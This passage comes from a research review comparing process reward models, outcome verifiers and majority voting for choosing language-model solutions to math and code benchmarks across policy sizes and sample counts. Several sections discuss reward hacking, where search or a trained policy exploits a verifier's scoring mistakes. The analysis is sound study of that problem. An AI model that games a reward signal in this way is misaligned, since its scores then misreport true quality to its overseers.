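Math-Shepherd's results suggest that the choice of problems also affects the gap between PRMs and ORMs. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues had stronger policies than the 2022 study and automatic labels for about 170,000 solutions, more than 100 times as many. Their PRM still beat the ORM by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, much as in 2022. The gap was bigger on MATH-500 for all three larger policies. Wang and colleagues think this is because GSM8K problems take fewer steps, so an ORM can do well without labels that show where the error is.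 Their labels come from final answers, though, which may make their PRM more like an ORM than a PRM trained on human labels would be. So more labelling may have contributed to Lightman and colleagues' 5.8-point gap, but it probably wouldn't have produced a gap that large on GSM8K.

MATH-500 also allows a comparison of policies on the same problems, and the strongest policy gained the most. GPT-4 scored 69.6% with voting and gained 8.6 points from its PRM, while the open models scored between 35.1% and 45.4% and gained between 1.6 and 5.1 points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a stronger policy were enough to make a PRM less useful. But GPT-4 also had a GPT-4-based verifier, human step labels and seven times as many samples. Any of these could outweigh the effect of a stronger policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether PRMs help stronger policies more or less.

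### The same policy before and after reinforcement learning

Two of the studies test shrinkage more directly, although neither was designed to do so. Both trained a policy by reinforcement learning with a PRM, then used a PRM to choose among the trained policy's solutions. Uesato and colleagues had the policy propose 96 candidates for each step, kept the one the PRM scored highest, and trained the policy on the finished solutions. Wang and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward from the PRM after every step.

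| Policy and test | Stage | Majority voting | PRM selection | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 70B, GSM8K | Before | 77.7% | 85.9% | 8.2 |
| | After | 82.4% | 87.1% | 4.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Before | 83.9% | 87.1% | 3.2 |
| | After | 87.4% | 88.4% | 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | Before | 35.1% | 37.3% | 2.2 |
| | After | 42.3% | 41.1% | −1.2 |

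The PRM's advantage over voting shrank in all three cases, and on MATH-500 the PRM ended up doing worse than voting. Less room to improve can't fully explain the MATH-500 result, because voting still got more than half the problems wrong. On GSM8K, the share of voting's errors that the PRM removed also fell, from 37% to 27% in the 2022 study and from 20% to 8% for Mistral-7B.

Wang and colleagues think that their original PRM was no longer good enough for the more powerful policy. Another possibility is that the policy had learned to write solutions that the PRM scores highly, so that its remaining mistakes were ones the PRM tends to miss. On MATH-500, the ORM went from 1.3 points above voting to 1.0 below, even though the policy had never trained against it. That fits the first explanation better, unless the two verifiers shared blind spots, which is possible because both started from Mistral-7B.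 Weighted voting with the PRM still beat plain voting by 1.2 points after the training, down from 3.2.

An out-of-date verifier can't explain everything, because the ORM's gain over voting also shrank when Uesato and colleagues trained ORMs on each improved policy's own solutions. They started from a policy that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt. The gain was 13.6 points for that policy, 7.2 after reinforcement learning on final answers, and 5.0 after reinforcement learning with an ORM. The share of voting's errors that the ORM removed fell much less, from 33% to 30% and then 27%. Most of the lost points therefore came from voting making fewer errors for the ORM to fix, which would reduce a PRM's gain in the same way.

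## Changing the size of the model being checked

Reinforcement learning changes how a policy writes as well as how often it is right, so comparing a policy before and after training can't isolate the effect of strength. A simpler test is to keep the PRM fixed and give it solutions from models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues did this with seven open PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The solutions came from Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama policies of 1 to 8 billion. The problems came from MATH-500 and AIME24, and most runs used 4, 16, 64 or 256 samples per problem.

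### Guided search and best-of-N

Liu and colleagues used the PRMs for best-of-N, beam search, and diverse verifier tree search. The last is a variant of beam search that divides the samples among separate trees, so the surviving solutions can't all descend from the same early step.

On MATH-500, both kinds of search did better than best-of-N with the small Qwen2.5 policies but worse with the large ones. Liu and colleagues explain that small policies rely on a verifier to choose each step, while large ones reason well enough without one.

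An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that every solution has ten steps, that one wrong step ruins it, and that each step is right with the same probability regardless of the others. Writing four complete solutions then costs as much as writing four candidates for each of the ten steps. If the PRM never makes a mistake, the two approaches solve these shares of problems:

| Chance that a step is right | One solution | Best of four solutions | Best of four candidates at every step |
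|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (weak policy) | 19.7% | 58.4% | 99.5% |
| 98% (strong policy) | 81.7% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Step-by-step guidance adds 41 points for the weak policy and about 0.1 points for the strong one. Real PRMs do make mistakes, and a search that drops its only sound line of reasoning can't recover it. The strong policy gains almost nothing to offset such losses.

Best-of-N still uses the PRM's scores, so only a comparison with majority voting can show whether those scores help a large policy.

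The best method also depends on how hard the problem is, as Snell and colleagues had found. For policies below 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search worked better on harder ones. From 7 to 32 billion, tree search did well on easy and medium problems and beam search did well on hard ones. For the 72-billion-parameter policy, best-of-N worked best at every level of difficulty.

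This last result doesn't quite fit their explanation. The hard problems are those the 72B policy itself rarely solves, so guidance ought to help there. The PRMs may judge a large policy's steps poorly on such problems. The result could also be due to chance, since at most 119 of the 500 problems are medium or hard for this policy.

The choice of PRM also matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested several with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. Search improved with more samples when they used newer PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math series, but it did worse than majority voting when they used Math-Shepherd or either of two PRMs from the RLHFlow project.

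In one of their examples, the same Llama policy looks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Guided by one RLHFlow PRM, it wrongly claims that 220 is a multiple of 30, triples it and answers 660, which also breaks the digit rule. That PRM scores the tripling step 0.87. Guided by the other RLHFlow PRM, the policy tries one candidate after another until it reaches 2220, the correct answer. Both final answers score 0.81. The size at which search stops helping therefore probably depends on the PRM as well as on the policy.

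### How much the gain falls

Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues report each policy's accuracy on MATH-500 with one sample, with majority voting, and with the best PRM-guided method they found for it. The last three columns are derived from those figures.

| Policy | One sample | Majority voting | Best PRM-guided result | Gain over one sample | Gain over voting | Share of voting's errors removed |
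|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 40.2 | 27.2 | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.4% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 36.8 | 19.8 | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 30.8 | 14.2 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 44.8 | 29.2 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.4% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 31.2 | 17.2 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 23.6 | 10.6 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 14.2 | 7.4 | 45% |
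| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2% | 85.6% | 91.0% | 10.8 | 5.4 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 36% |

The gain over voting, in points, falls steeply in both families. Among the Qwen2.5 policies, it drops from 29.2 points to 4.6. The share of voting's errors that PRM guidance removes falls much less, from 55% for the smallest Qwen2.5 policy to 36% for the largest. The three Llama policies show no clear trend in this share, though they cover a narrower range of strength.

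Liu and colleagues express the gain as a percentage of single-sample accuracy, which makes the decline look larger, from 141.8% to 9.5%. On that measure, a policy that is already 84% accurate could improve by at most about 19%, even with perfect selection. The share of errors removed has no such built-in decline.

The share of headroom captured is harder to work out, because the paper plots pass@N without giving the numbers for each policy. Pass@N also isn't a strict limit on guided search, which can produce solutions that ordinary sampling would have missed.

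As the Qwen2.5 policies grow from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the best PRM-guided result stays near 91%, while voting rises from 83.6% to 87.2%. At least some of the remaining problems are solvable and correctly marked, since DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3% on the same test without a PRM, according to Liu and colleagues. Either the Qwen2.5 policies seldom write correct solutions to these problems, which would not be a failure of the PRMs, or the PRMs fail to pick out the correct solutions they are given.

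These figures use the best combination of PRM and method for each policy, which favors the PRM because there is no such choice for voting. It also means that the PRM can change from row to row. The 7B policy reaches 91.0% with a 72B PRM but only 88.0% with a 7B one. Using the 7B PRM would cut the gain over voting from 7.4 points to 4.4 and the share of errors removed from 45% to 27%. Swapping the PRM therefore changes that share as much as going from the smallest Qwen2.5 policy to the largest. The rise in the gain between the 32B and 72B policies amounts to five problems out of 500, so it is probably noise.

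The result can also change with the benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested two policies with 7 billion parameters: the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger model that DeepSeek distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, PRM guidance added 14.2 points to the ordinary model's single-sample accuracy and 2.8 to the distilled model's. On AIME24, a harder test, it raised the ordinary model from 4 problems solved to 11 and the distilled model from 19 to 25. The stronger model gained almost as many problems as the weaker one, and guidance removed 55% of its errors, compared with 27% of the weaker model's. There are no voting scores for these AIME24 runs, and voting alone may account for much of the gain, as it did for QwQ-32B on AIME25.

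### One PRM on newer policies

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the PRM the same across the models being checked. It uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the seven PRMs above, to choose among newer models' solutions to MATH-500 problems. The accuracies are averages of the best-of-N results at N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The outcome-trained verifier in the table learns only from final answers, with every step labeled by the outcome of the whole solution.

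| Policy | One sample | Outcome-trained verifier | PRM | PRM's gain over one sample | Share of single-sample errors removed | PRM's gain over outcome-trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 14.1 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 84.1% | 83.5% | 6.1 | 27% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 3.2 | 15% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 17.0 | 30% | 0.1 |
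| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.0% | 75.5% | 77.1% | 8.1 | 26% | 1.6 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the relative gain falls along with the gain in points. Having fewer errors to remove can't fully explain this, because the PRM also removes a smaller share of them.

The two Llama models have the same number of parameters, but the later one is much stronger. The PRM's gain in points is half as large for the later model, while the share of errors removed falls only from 30% to 26%. Most of the lost gain is therefore due to the stronger model making fewer errors to begin with. This is only one pair of models, but it is a useful check on studies that treat parameter count and strength as the same thing.

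The PRM's gain over the outcome-trained verifier disappeared as the Qwen3 policies grew, but increased from the smaller Llama model to the larger one. Neither trend is strong evidence, because the differences are small and the two verifiers had different training data. Gan and colleagues also trained a PRM on both step labels and outcome labels. It estimates how likely each step is to break a sound argument and how likely it is to repair an earlier error. For every policy, this PRM matched the outcome-trained verifier or beat it by at most 0.9 points. Its advantage showed no trend by size and was small even for the weakest policies.

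The full comparison includes a sixth policy, an 8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. It scored 51.6% with one sample, far below the 92.4% that Liu and colleagues give for an older distilled model of similar size. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on the length of solutions, probably held it back, so its result is weak evidence about how well PRMs work with strong policies.

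### Three policies against majority voting

Gan and colleagues don't report majority voting. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report it in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* for three policies of nearly equal size but very different ability. They trained six PRMs from the same 7B base model on the Math-Shepherd solutions and used each for best-of-N on MATH-500.

The PRMs differ in how they turn final answers into step scores. LCA, Jia and colleagues' method, treats a solution as roughly as good as its worst step. MathShepherd and OmegaPRM estimate step labels from completions, and SCAN is meant to correct errors in such labels. PQM learns to rank steps against each other, while ImplicitPRM compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the text. The table shows accuracy with 64 samples, with the advantage over voting in brackets.

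| Selection method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.8% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| LCA | 35.4% (+12.6) | 67.8% (+4.6) | 71.4% (+0.8) |
| SCAN | 33.6% (+10.8) | 66.4% (+3.2) | 69.2% (−1.4) |
| MathShepherd | 33.2% (+10.4) | 65.4% (+2.2) | 69.6% (−1.0) |
| PQM | 28.8% (+6.0) | 60.4% (−2.8) | 70.4% (−0.2) |
| ImplicitPRM | 17.6% (−5.2) | 62.8% (−0.4) | 69.2% (−1.4) |
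| OmegaPRM | 17.2% (−5.6) | 57.4% (−5.8) | 68.4% (−2.2) |
| Average advantage | +4.8 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

With Qwen, the strongest policy, five of the six PRMs do worse than voting, and LCA beats it by 0.8 points, or four problems. LCA makes 16% fewer errors than voting with Mistral, 12.5% fewer with Llama and 3% fewer with Qwen. The drop from Llama to Qwen is hard to explain by a lack of errors to fix, since voting still gets 29% of the problems wrong with Qwen. But for some of those problems, none of the 64 solutions may have been right.

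The decline isn't universal even here. ImplicitPRM and OmegaPRM lose to voting at every level of strength. With only eight samples, though, ImplicitPRM has a larger advantage with the two stronger policies, Llama (2.8 points) and Qwen (2.6), than with the weakest, Mistral (0.8).

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B on the same 500 problems, and a 7B PRM gained 4.4 points over voting. The two studies' set-ups must have differed somewhat, because voting scored 83.6% in one and 70.6% in the other. Still, the better result came with the stronger verifier. Jia and colleagues report an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench for LCA, about half of what Feng and colleagues measured for a 72B PRM. An advantage of zero for a given policy may therefore mean only that the PRM is mediocre.

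### Programs instead of mathematics

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on programming. They trained a 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and used it to choose among eight programs from Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models.

| Benchmark | Voting, 7B policy | PRM's gain | Voting, 32B policy | PRM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
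| HumanEval+ | 81.5% | 4.5 | 85.8% | 5.7 |
| MBPP+ | 73.7% | 3.6 | 77.6% | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.6% | 7.0 | 28.2% | 2.1 |
| BigCodeBench | 50.7% | 3.5 | 59.4% | 0.7 |

The gain over voting falls on three of the benchmarks and rises on HumanEval+, where the PRM removes 40% of voting's errors, up from 24%. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the 1.2-point rise amounts to about two problems. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a PRM trained on code, the gain again rose slightly on HumanEval+ and fell on the other three.

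LiveCodeBench is the most informative of the four benchmarks because neither policy is close to solving it, yet the PRM's gain still dropped by more than two thirds. Low headroom could be the cause, but we can't tell without pass@8. Voting is also a weaker baseline for programs than for numerical answers, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. For the 7B policy, voting beat a single sample by little more than one point on average.

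### Size and the match between policy and PRM

In all these experiments, changing the policy also changes how well it matches the PRM. A 7B PRM is fourteen times as large as the smallest Qwen2.5 policy and a tenth the size of the largest. Guided search with such a PRM lets a small policy benefit from a larger model's mathematical knowledge, so some of the large gains for the smallest policies may come simply from adding a stronger model.

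Size can't be the whole explanation, though. In Gan and colleagues' comparison, the 7B PRM removed more than a quarter of the errors of a Llama policy ten times its size, but only 15% of the errors of Qwen3-8B, a model about its own size. Liu and colleagues also got good results from a 7B PRM with their 72B policy.

The source of the PRM's training data also matters. According to Liu and colleagues, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B generated the Math-Shepherd solutions. The weakest policy in Jia and colleagues' table is also a Mistral-7B, so it had the most errors to fix and its writing most resembled the PRMs' training data. Either fact could explain why it gained the most.

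Comparing policies with similar accuracy gives some idea of how large such effects can be. In Gan and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.3-70B have similar single-sample scores, at 65.8% and 69.0%. The same PRM removes 41% of Qwen3-1.7B's errors and 26% of Llama-3.3-70B's. That 15-point gap is as large as many of the declines that look like effects of strength. It might arise because the PRM is also a Qwen model, or because the smaller model's solutions are more varied.

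The range of models and problems is also narrow. Nearly all the policies belong to the Qwen and Llama families, and none in the size comparisons has more than 72 billion parameters. Apart from the programming tests, the problems are all mathematical, with short final answers. The strongest policy in Liu and colleagues' size comparison scores 84% on MATH-500 with one sample, more than eight points below their own distilled 7B model.

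## Number of samples and difficulty of problems

A benchmark score averages over problems that a policy nearly always solves, sometimes solves and almost never solves. A PRM can't help equally with all of them. If it helps mainly with problems the policy sometimes solves, its advantage could disappear on MATH-500 as policies improve but reappear on harder problems that the stronger policies solve only sometimes. The number of samples also matters, because a larger set is more likely to include a rare correct solution for the PRM to find.

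### What more samples do to each method

With more samples, majority voting settles on the policy's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. According to a bound in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), the probability that voting picks the right answer is at most e^(−N(√0.4 − √0.3)²), where N is the number of samples. This upper bound is 63% for 64 samples, 16% for 256, and less than 0.1% for 1,000.

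Weighted voting also converges as the number of samples grows, as *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves, but its limit depends on the verifier as well as the policy. With many samples, each answer's total is proportional to its share of the samples times the average score of its solutions. Suppose 30% of samples reach the right answer and 40% reach the most common wrong one. If the PRM gives these two groups average scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.24 to 0.20. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, it loses by 0.18 to 0.20. A PRM can therefore score correct solutions higher on average and still fail to overturn the vote. In the paper's experiments, weighted voting consistently beat plain voting.

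With best-of-N, a larger set of samples is more likely to include a rare correct solution, but also more likely to include a wrong solution that the PRM gives a top score. If 1% of samples are such wrong solutions, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 15% at N = 16 and 92% at N = 256.

This invented example shows how the two effects combine. On an easy problem, 90% of samples are correct, and on a hard one, 2% are. On both, 1% of samples are wrong solutions that the PRM scores above every correct one. The PRM gives all other wrong solutions low scores.

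| Samples | Chance that a fooling solution appears | Best-of-N on the easy problem | Best-of-N on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 96% | 8% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% | 24% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% | 38% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% | 8% |

Best-of-N works best with two samples on the easy problem and about 54 on the hard one. Voting with 64 samples would almost always solve the easy problem, but it would almost never solve the hard one if some wrong answer were much more common than the right one. So the same PRM, with the same rate of bad mistakes, hurts on the easy problem and helps on the hard one.

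This kind of decline is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The selection for high scores is so strong that it mostly picks answers the verifier has wrongly scored highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same explanation for why best-of-N can get worse as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a rise and fall of this kind on GSM8K.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four courses that true quality can take as selection gets stronger: it can keep improving, improve and then get worse, get worse and then improve, or get worse from the start. The solutions chosen by Lightman and colleagues' PRM seem to have kept improving, since its lead over voting was still widening with hundreds of samples. Wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly must have been much rarer there than in the example.

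A PRM can also fail at best-of-N without any fooling solutions, if its scores reflect how hard a problem is instead of how good each solution is. Suppose a PRM scores every solution to an easy problem 0.9 and every solution to a hard one 0.2. Across the benchmark, its high scores would go mostly to correct solutions, so it would look accurate, but it couldn't tell two solutions to the same problem apart. *Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) proves that a scorer's accuracy across problems can be arbitrarily close to perfect while its choice among solutions to each problem is no better than random.

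That paper is about diffusion language models, which don't write text strictly from left to right. In its experiments, voting and selection by an ORM improved with more candidates, while selection by one type of PRM stayed near single-sample accuracy and dipped with many candidates. The proof shows only that tracking difficulty could cause such a result. Another PRM in the same study had some ability to distinguish solutions to the same problem.

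### Snell and colleagues' five levels of difficulty

The idea that PRMs are most useful on problems of middling difficulty comes largely from experiments that Snell and colleagues did in 2024. Their policy was PaLM 2-S*, a version of a 2023 Google model that is now very old. They chose it because it could solve some of the problems in MATH-500, but far from all of them.

They first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, a human-labelled dataset, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited its mistakes. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too different from PaLM 2's. So they trained a new PRM on completion-based labels for PaLM 2's own solutions, with 16 solutions per question and 16 completions per step. PRMs in the literature rarely match the policy this closely.

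To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 solutions to each test problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by the share that were correct. These groups were better than MATH's own difficulty labels at predicting which method would work. Sorting by the PRM's average score, which doesn't require knowing the answers, gave similar trends. Their PRM was evidently good at telling hard problems from easy ones, but that doesn't mean it was good at choosing among solutions to the same problem.

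They then compared beam search with best-of-N at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples. Averaged over all the problems, beam search was well ahead at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. The results by difficulty were quite different from each other:

| Difficulty for the policy | Beam search compared with best-of-N |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Beam search gets worse as the budget grows, best-of-N doesn't |
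| Third and fourth groups | Beam search is consistently better |
| Hardest group | Neither makes much progress |

Snell and colleagues argue that the PRM already scores most solutions to easy problems correctly, so searching harder mainly amplifies its errors. On harder problems, the policy is less likely to find a correct solution by itself, so guidance at each step can help more.

Over-optimisation is visible in some of the solutions that beam search found, which ended in repetitive steps with little content or were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which has the policy write up to three more steps before the PRM scores the current one. This should make the scores more accurate, but each candidate takes more computation, and the method generally did worse than the others when given the same amount. Snell and colleagues suspect that it exploited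 the PRM's mistakes the most because it was the most powerful search.

Choosing the best search method for each level of difficulty nearly matched best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. These counts exclude the 2,048 samples per problem used to measure difficulty.

Snell and colleagues' best-of-N is weighted voting, so both methods they compare use the PRM. Their results by difficulty show when a PRM is better used for search than for choosing among finished solutions. They don't show that the PRM itself was most useful on problems of medium difficulty. Showing where a PRM is better than no PRM would require a comparison with plain majority voting.

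Snell and colleagues compared the PRM with an ORM, though not by difficulty. The PRM did better, and its lead grew with the number of samples. This is curious because they used only the PRM's score for the last step, so both verifiers were in effect scoring whole solutions. They suggest that the step labels may have helped mainly by teaching the model better internal representations during training. If so, step labels can be useful even when nobody uses the scores for individual steps.

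### A PRM or a larger model

Snell and colleagues also asked whether computation is better used for more samples or for a larger model. They compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once.

The small model can generate more samples with the same total computation because each of its solutions takes a fourteenth as much and training it also took less. Let X be the computation used to train the small model, Y the computation it needs to answer every question once, and M the ratio of the large model's size to the small model's. The large model uses M(X + Y) in total, so the small model can match that total by using M + (M − 1)X/Y times its normal amount on answering. Snell and colleagues use the standard estimate that training takes three times as much computation per token (a short unit of text) as generating, so X/Y is 3/R, where R is the number of tokens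 the model generates in use for each token of training.

For M = 14, the budgets work out as follows:

| R | Samples per question that the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The small model with extra computation generally did better on easy and medium-difficulty questions when use was light, while the larger model did better on the hardest questions or when use was heavy. The pattern was similar when the small model used the extra computation to revise its own answers instead of for PRM search.

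A PRM could therefore reasonably substitute for a stronger model only on problems the weaker model could already sometimes solve. But Snell and colleagues never gave the larger model a PRM, so they didn't test whether it would have gained less from one than the smaller model did, or whether it would have gained on questions too hard for the smaller model.

### Correct solutions that nobody finds

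If too few samples were the main reason PRMs fail on hard problems, more sampling would fix those failures. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, they compared pass@N, which they call "coverage", with the accuracy of majority voting and of selection with reward models. The table shows the selection method that improved the most.

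| Samples | pass@N | Accuracy after selection | Correct answer sampled but not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% | 42.4% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% | 57.0% |

Drawing a hundred times as many samples produced a correct answer to about 20 more problems, but selection methods picked a correct answer for only about one more. Brown and colleagues found that the accuracy of voting and reward models generally levelled off at around 100 samples.

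Some of the extra coverage probably comes from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters. It solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. A model this weak probably did not reach most of those answers by reasoning.

Extra samples help when software can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues with tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, because the additional samples included correct solutions that could be identified by running the tests.

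Brown and colleagues' conclusion is about reward models in general. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem with a PRM. Pass@N was far above best-of-N, so the policy generated correct solutions that the PRM didn't rank highly. Searching step by step with the PRM did no better than best-of-N and used more compute.

Sampling more is a poor way to solve hard problems because it also produces more wrong solutions that fool the PRM. If 0.1% of a policy's solutions to a problem are correct, it takes 1,000 samples to have a 63% chance of getting at least one correct solution. If 1% of the solutions are of a type that fools the PRM, the chance of getting at least one of those is 15% with 16 samples but nearly 100% with 1,000. Keeping that chance at 15% with 1,000 samples would require a rate of about 0.016%, around 60 times lower. So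 even if the policy stays the same, a PRM has to become much more reliable as problems get harder.

### When voting beats the PRM on hard problems

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (May 2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that best-of-N with a PRM beat majority voting on GSM8K, the easiest of their benchmarks, but did worse than majority voting on the hardest problems. This seems to contradict the usual view.

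They mainly study two reinforcement learning methods, ED-iDPO and ED-GRPO, that encourage a policy to write more varied solutions. They trained separate policies for each of three datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for GSM8K and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for MATH. The third dataset, s1K, has 1,000 hard questions with long worked solutions, often over 10,000 tokens. For s1K, they started from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had first learned to imitate those solutions. They tested the s1K policy on 1,000 separate but similar questions (s1K-eval) and on five other benchmarks.

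The table shows results with ten samples and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the stronger of the two PRMs tested. The gains are best-of-N minus majority voting, and the accuracies are for ED-iDPO.

| Policy trained on | Test | One sample | Majority voting | PRM best-of-N | Gain, ED-iDPO | Gain, ED-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 81.5% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| MATH | MATH | 73.0% | 77.8% | 80.2% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
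| s1K | MATH-500 | 77.0% | 84.6% | 79.6% | −5.0 | −5.4 |
| s1K | OlympiadBench | 42.6% | 52.8% | 48.1% | −4.7 | −6.7 |
| s1K | Minerva | 38.6% | 44.5% | 47.1% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| s1K | s1K-eval | 36.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| s1K | AIME24 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| s1K | AIME25 | 13.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.0 | −3.3 |

Li and colleagues attribute the result to difficulty because they think reward models don't transfer well to complex reasoning. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the results in the table. The problems in MATH-500 come from MATH, and the two policies have similar single-sample accuracy on these tests, yet the PRM beats voting with one policy and loses by about five points with the other. With the s1K policy, the PRM loses to voting on MATH-500, where the policy solves most problems, but beats it on Minerva, where the policy solves far fewer.

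The policy writes differently in the two MATH rows. The PRM's choices were right about 80% of the time in both, while voting rose from 77.8% to 84.6%. One likely reason the PRM didn't improve along with voting is that it learned from the much shorter solutions of Qwen's mathematics models. This comparison is also imperfect, because Li and colleagues graded the other policy's MATH answers by exact matching and used a language model to judge all the s1K policy's tests. But voting and best-of-N had the same grader within each row, so the difference in grading is unlikely to have changed which method did better.

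The quality of the PRM also affects where voting beats best-of-N. With the weaker PRM, Skywork-PRM-1.5B, best-of-N still beat voting on GSM8K but lost to it on MATH, by 2.4 points with ED-iDPO and 2.8 with ED-GRPO.

The simplest way to reconcile these results with the view that PRMs help most on problems of medium difficulty is that GSM8K was of medium difficulty for its policy and s1K was too hard. But voting raised accuracy on s1K-eval from 36.9% to 48.8%, so correct answers can't have been scarce on all those problems, and the PRM still did worse than voting.

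A better explanation is that the two studies used different PRMs and chose answers differently. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on their policy's own solutions and gave every solution a weighted vote. Li and colleagues used off-the-shelf PRMs, and a single overrated solution could decide the answer. The type of problem may matter too. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* found that its PRM's scores matched correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM had trained on, than on other benchmarks. This would help explain the losses on OlympiadBench and s1K-eval, but not the one on MATH-500.

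If these explanations are right, weighted voting with a PRM trained on the s1K policy's own solutions should beat plain voting on s1K-eval, with the largest gains on problems that the policy sometimes solves. If plain voting still did better, the view that PRMs help most on problems of medium difficulty would be wrong for this policy.

### Whether the useful range moves

How difficult a problem is depends on the policy. A verifier can do better than majority voting on a problem only if a correct solution appears among the samples but its answer isn't the most common one. When a stronger policy replaces a weaker one, different problems meet this condition.

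Here is an invented example with three problems:

| Problem | Correct solutions from the weak policy | Correct solutions from the strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% |
| B | 10% | 60% |
| C | 0.1% | 10% |

Suppose that each policy writes 64 solutions per problem, and that on any problem a policy gets right at most 10% of the time, some wrong answer is more common than the right one. With the weak policy, voting solves A. A PRM could also help solve B, because at least one of the 64 solutions is almost certain to be correct. It could rarely help with C, because there is only a 6% chance that any of the solutions is correct. With the strong policy, voting solves A and B, so a PRM could help only on C.

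As the policy improved, the PRM's advantage would vanish on a benchmark made up of problems like A and B, but would shift to harder problems on a benchmark that included ones like C. This possibility is hopeful for PRMs, since there will always be harder problems. If it is correct, a PRM will add about as much for a strong policy as for a weak one when each is tested on problems chosen so that their success rates are equal. If PRMs really help less as policies get stronger, the gain should be smaller for the strong policy even in that test.

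Brown and colleagues provide some evidence that headroom moves in this way. They plotted pass@N against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale for models of different sizes. Within a family, the curves had nearly the same S shape but started at different points. A stronger model therefore behaves roughly like a weaker one given a fixed multiple as many samples. The stronger model is near the flat top of the curve on easy problems, where extra samples add little, but it should be on the steep part on harder problems, with as much headroom as the weaker model had on the easier ones.

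But the evidence on whether PRMs use this headroom is mixed. On AIME24, Liu and colleagues' distilled 7B model improved over a single sample almost as much as the ordinary one, as the hypothesis predicts. However, search was the best method for smaller policies on problems that were hard for them, but not for the 72B policy on problems that were hard for it.

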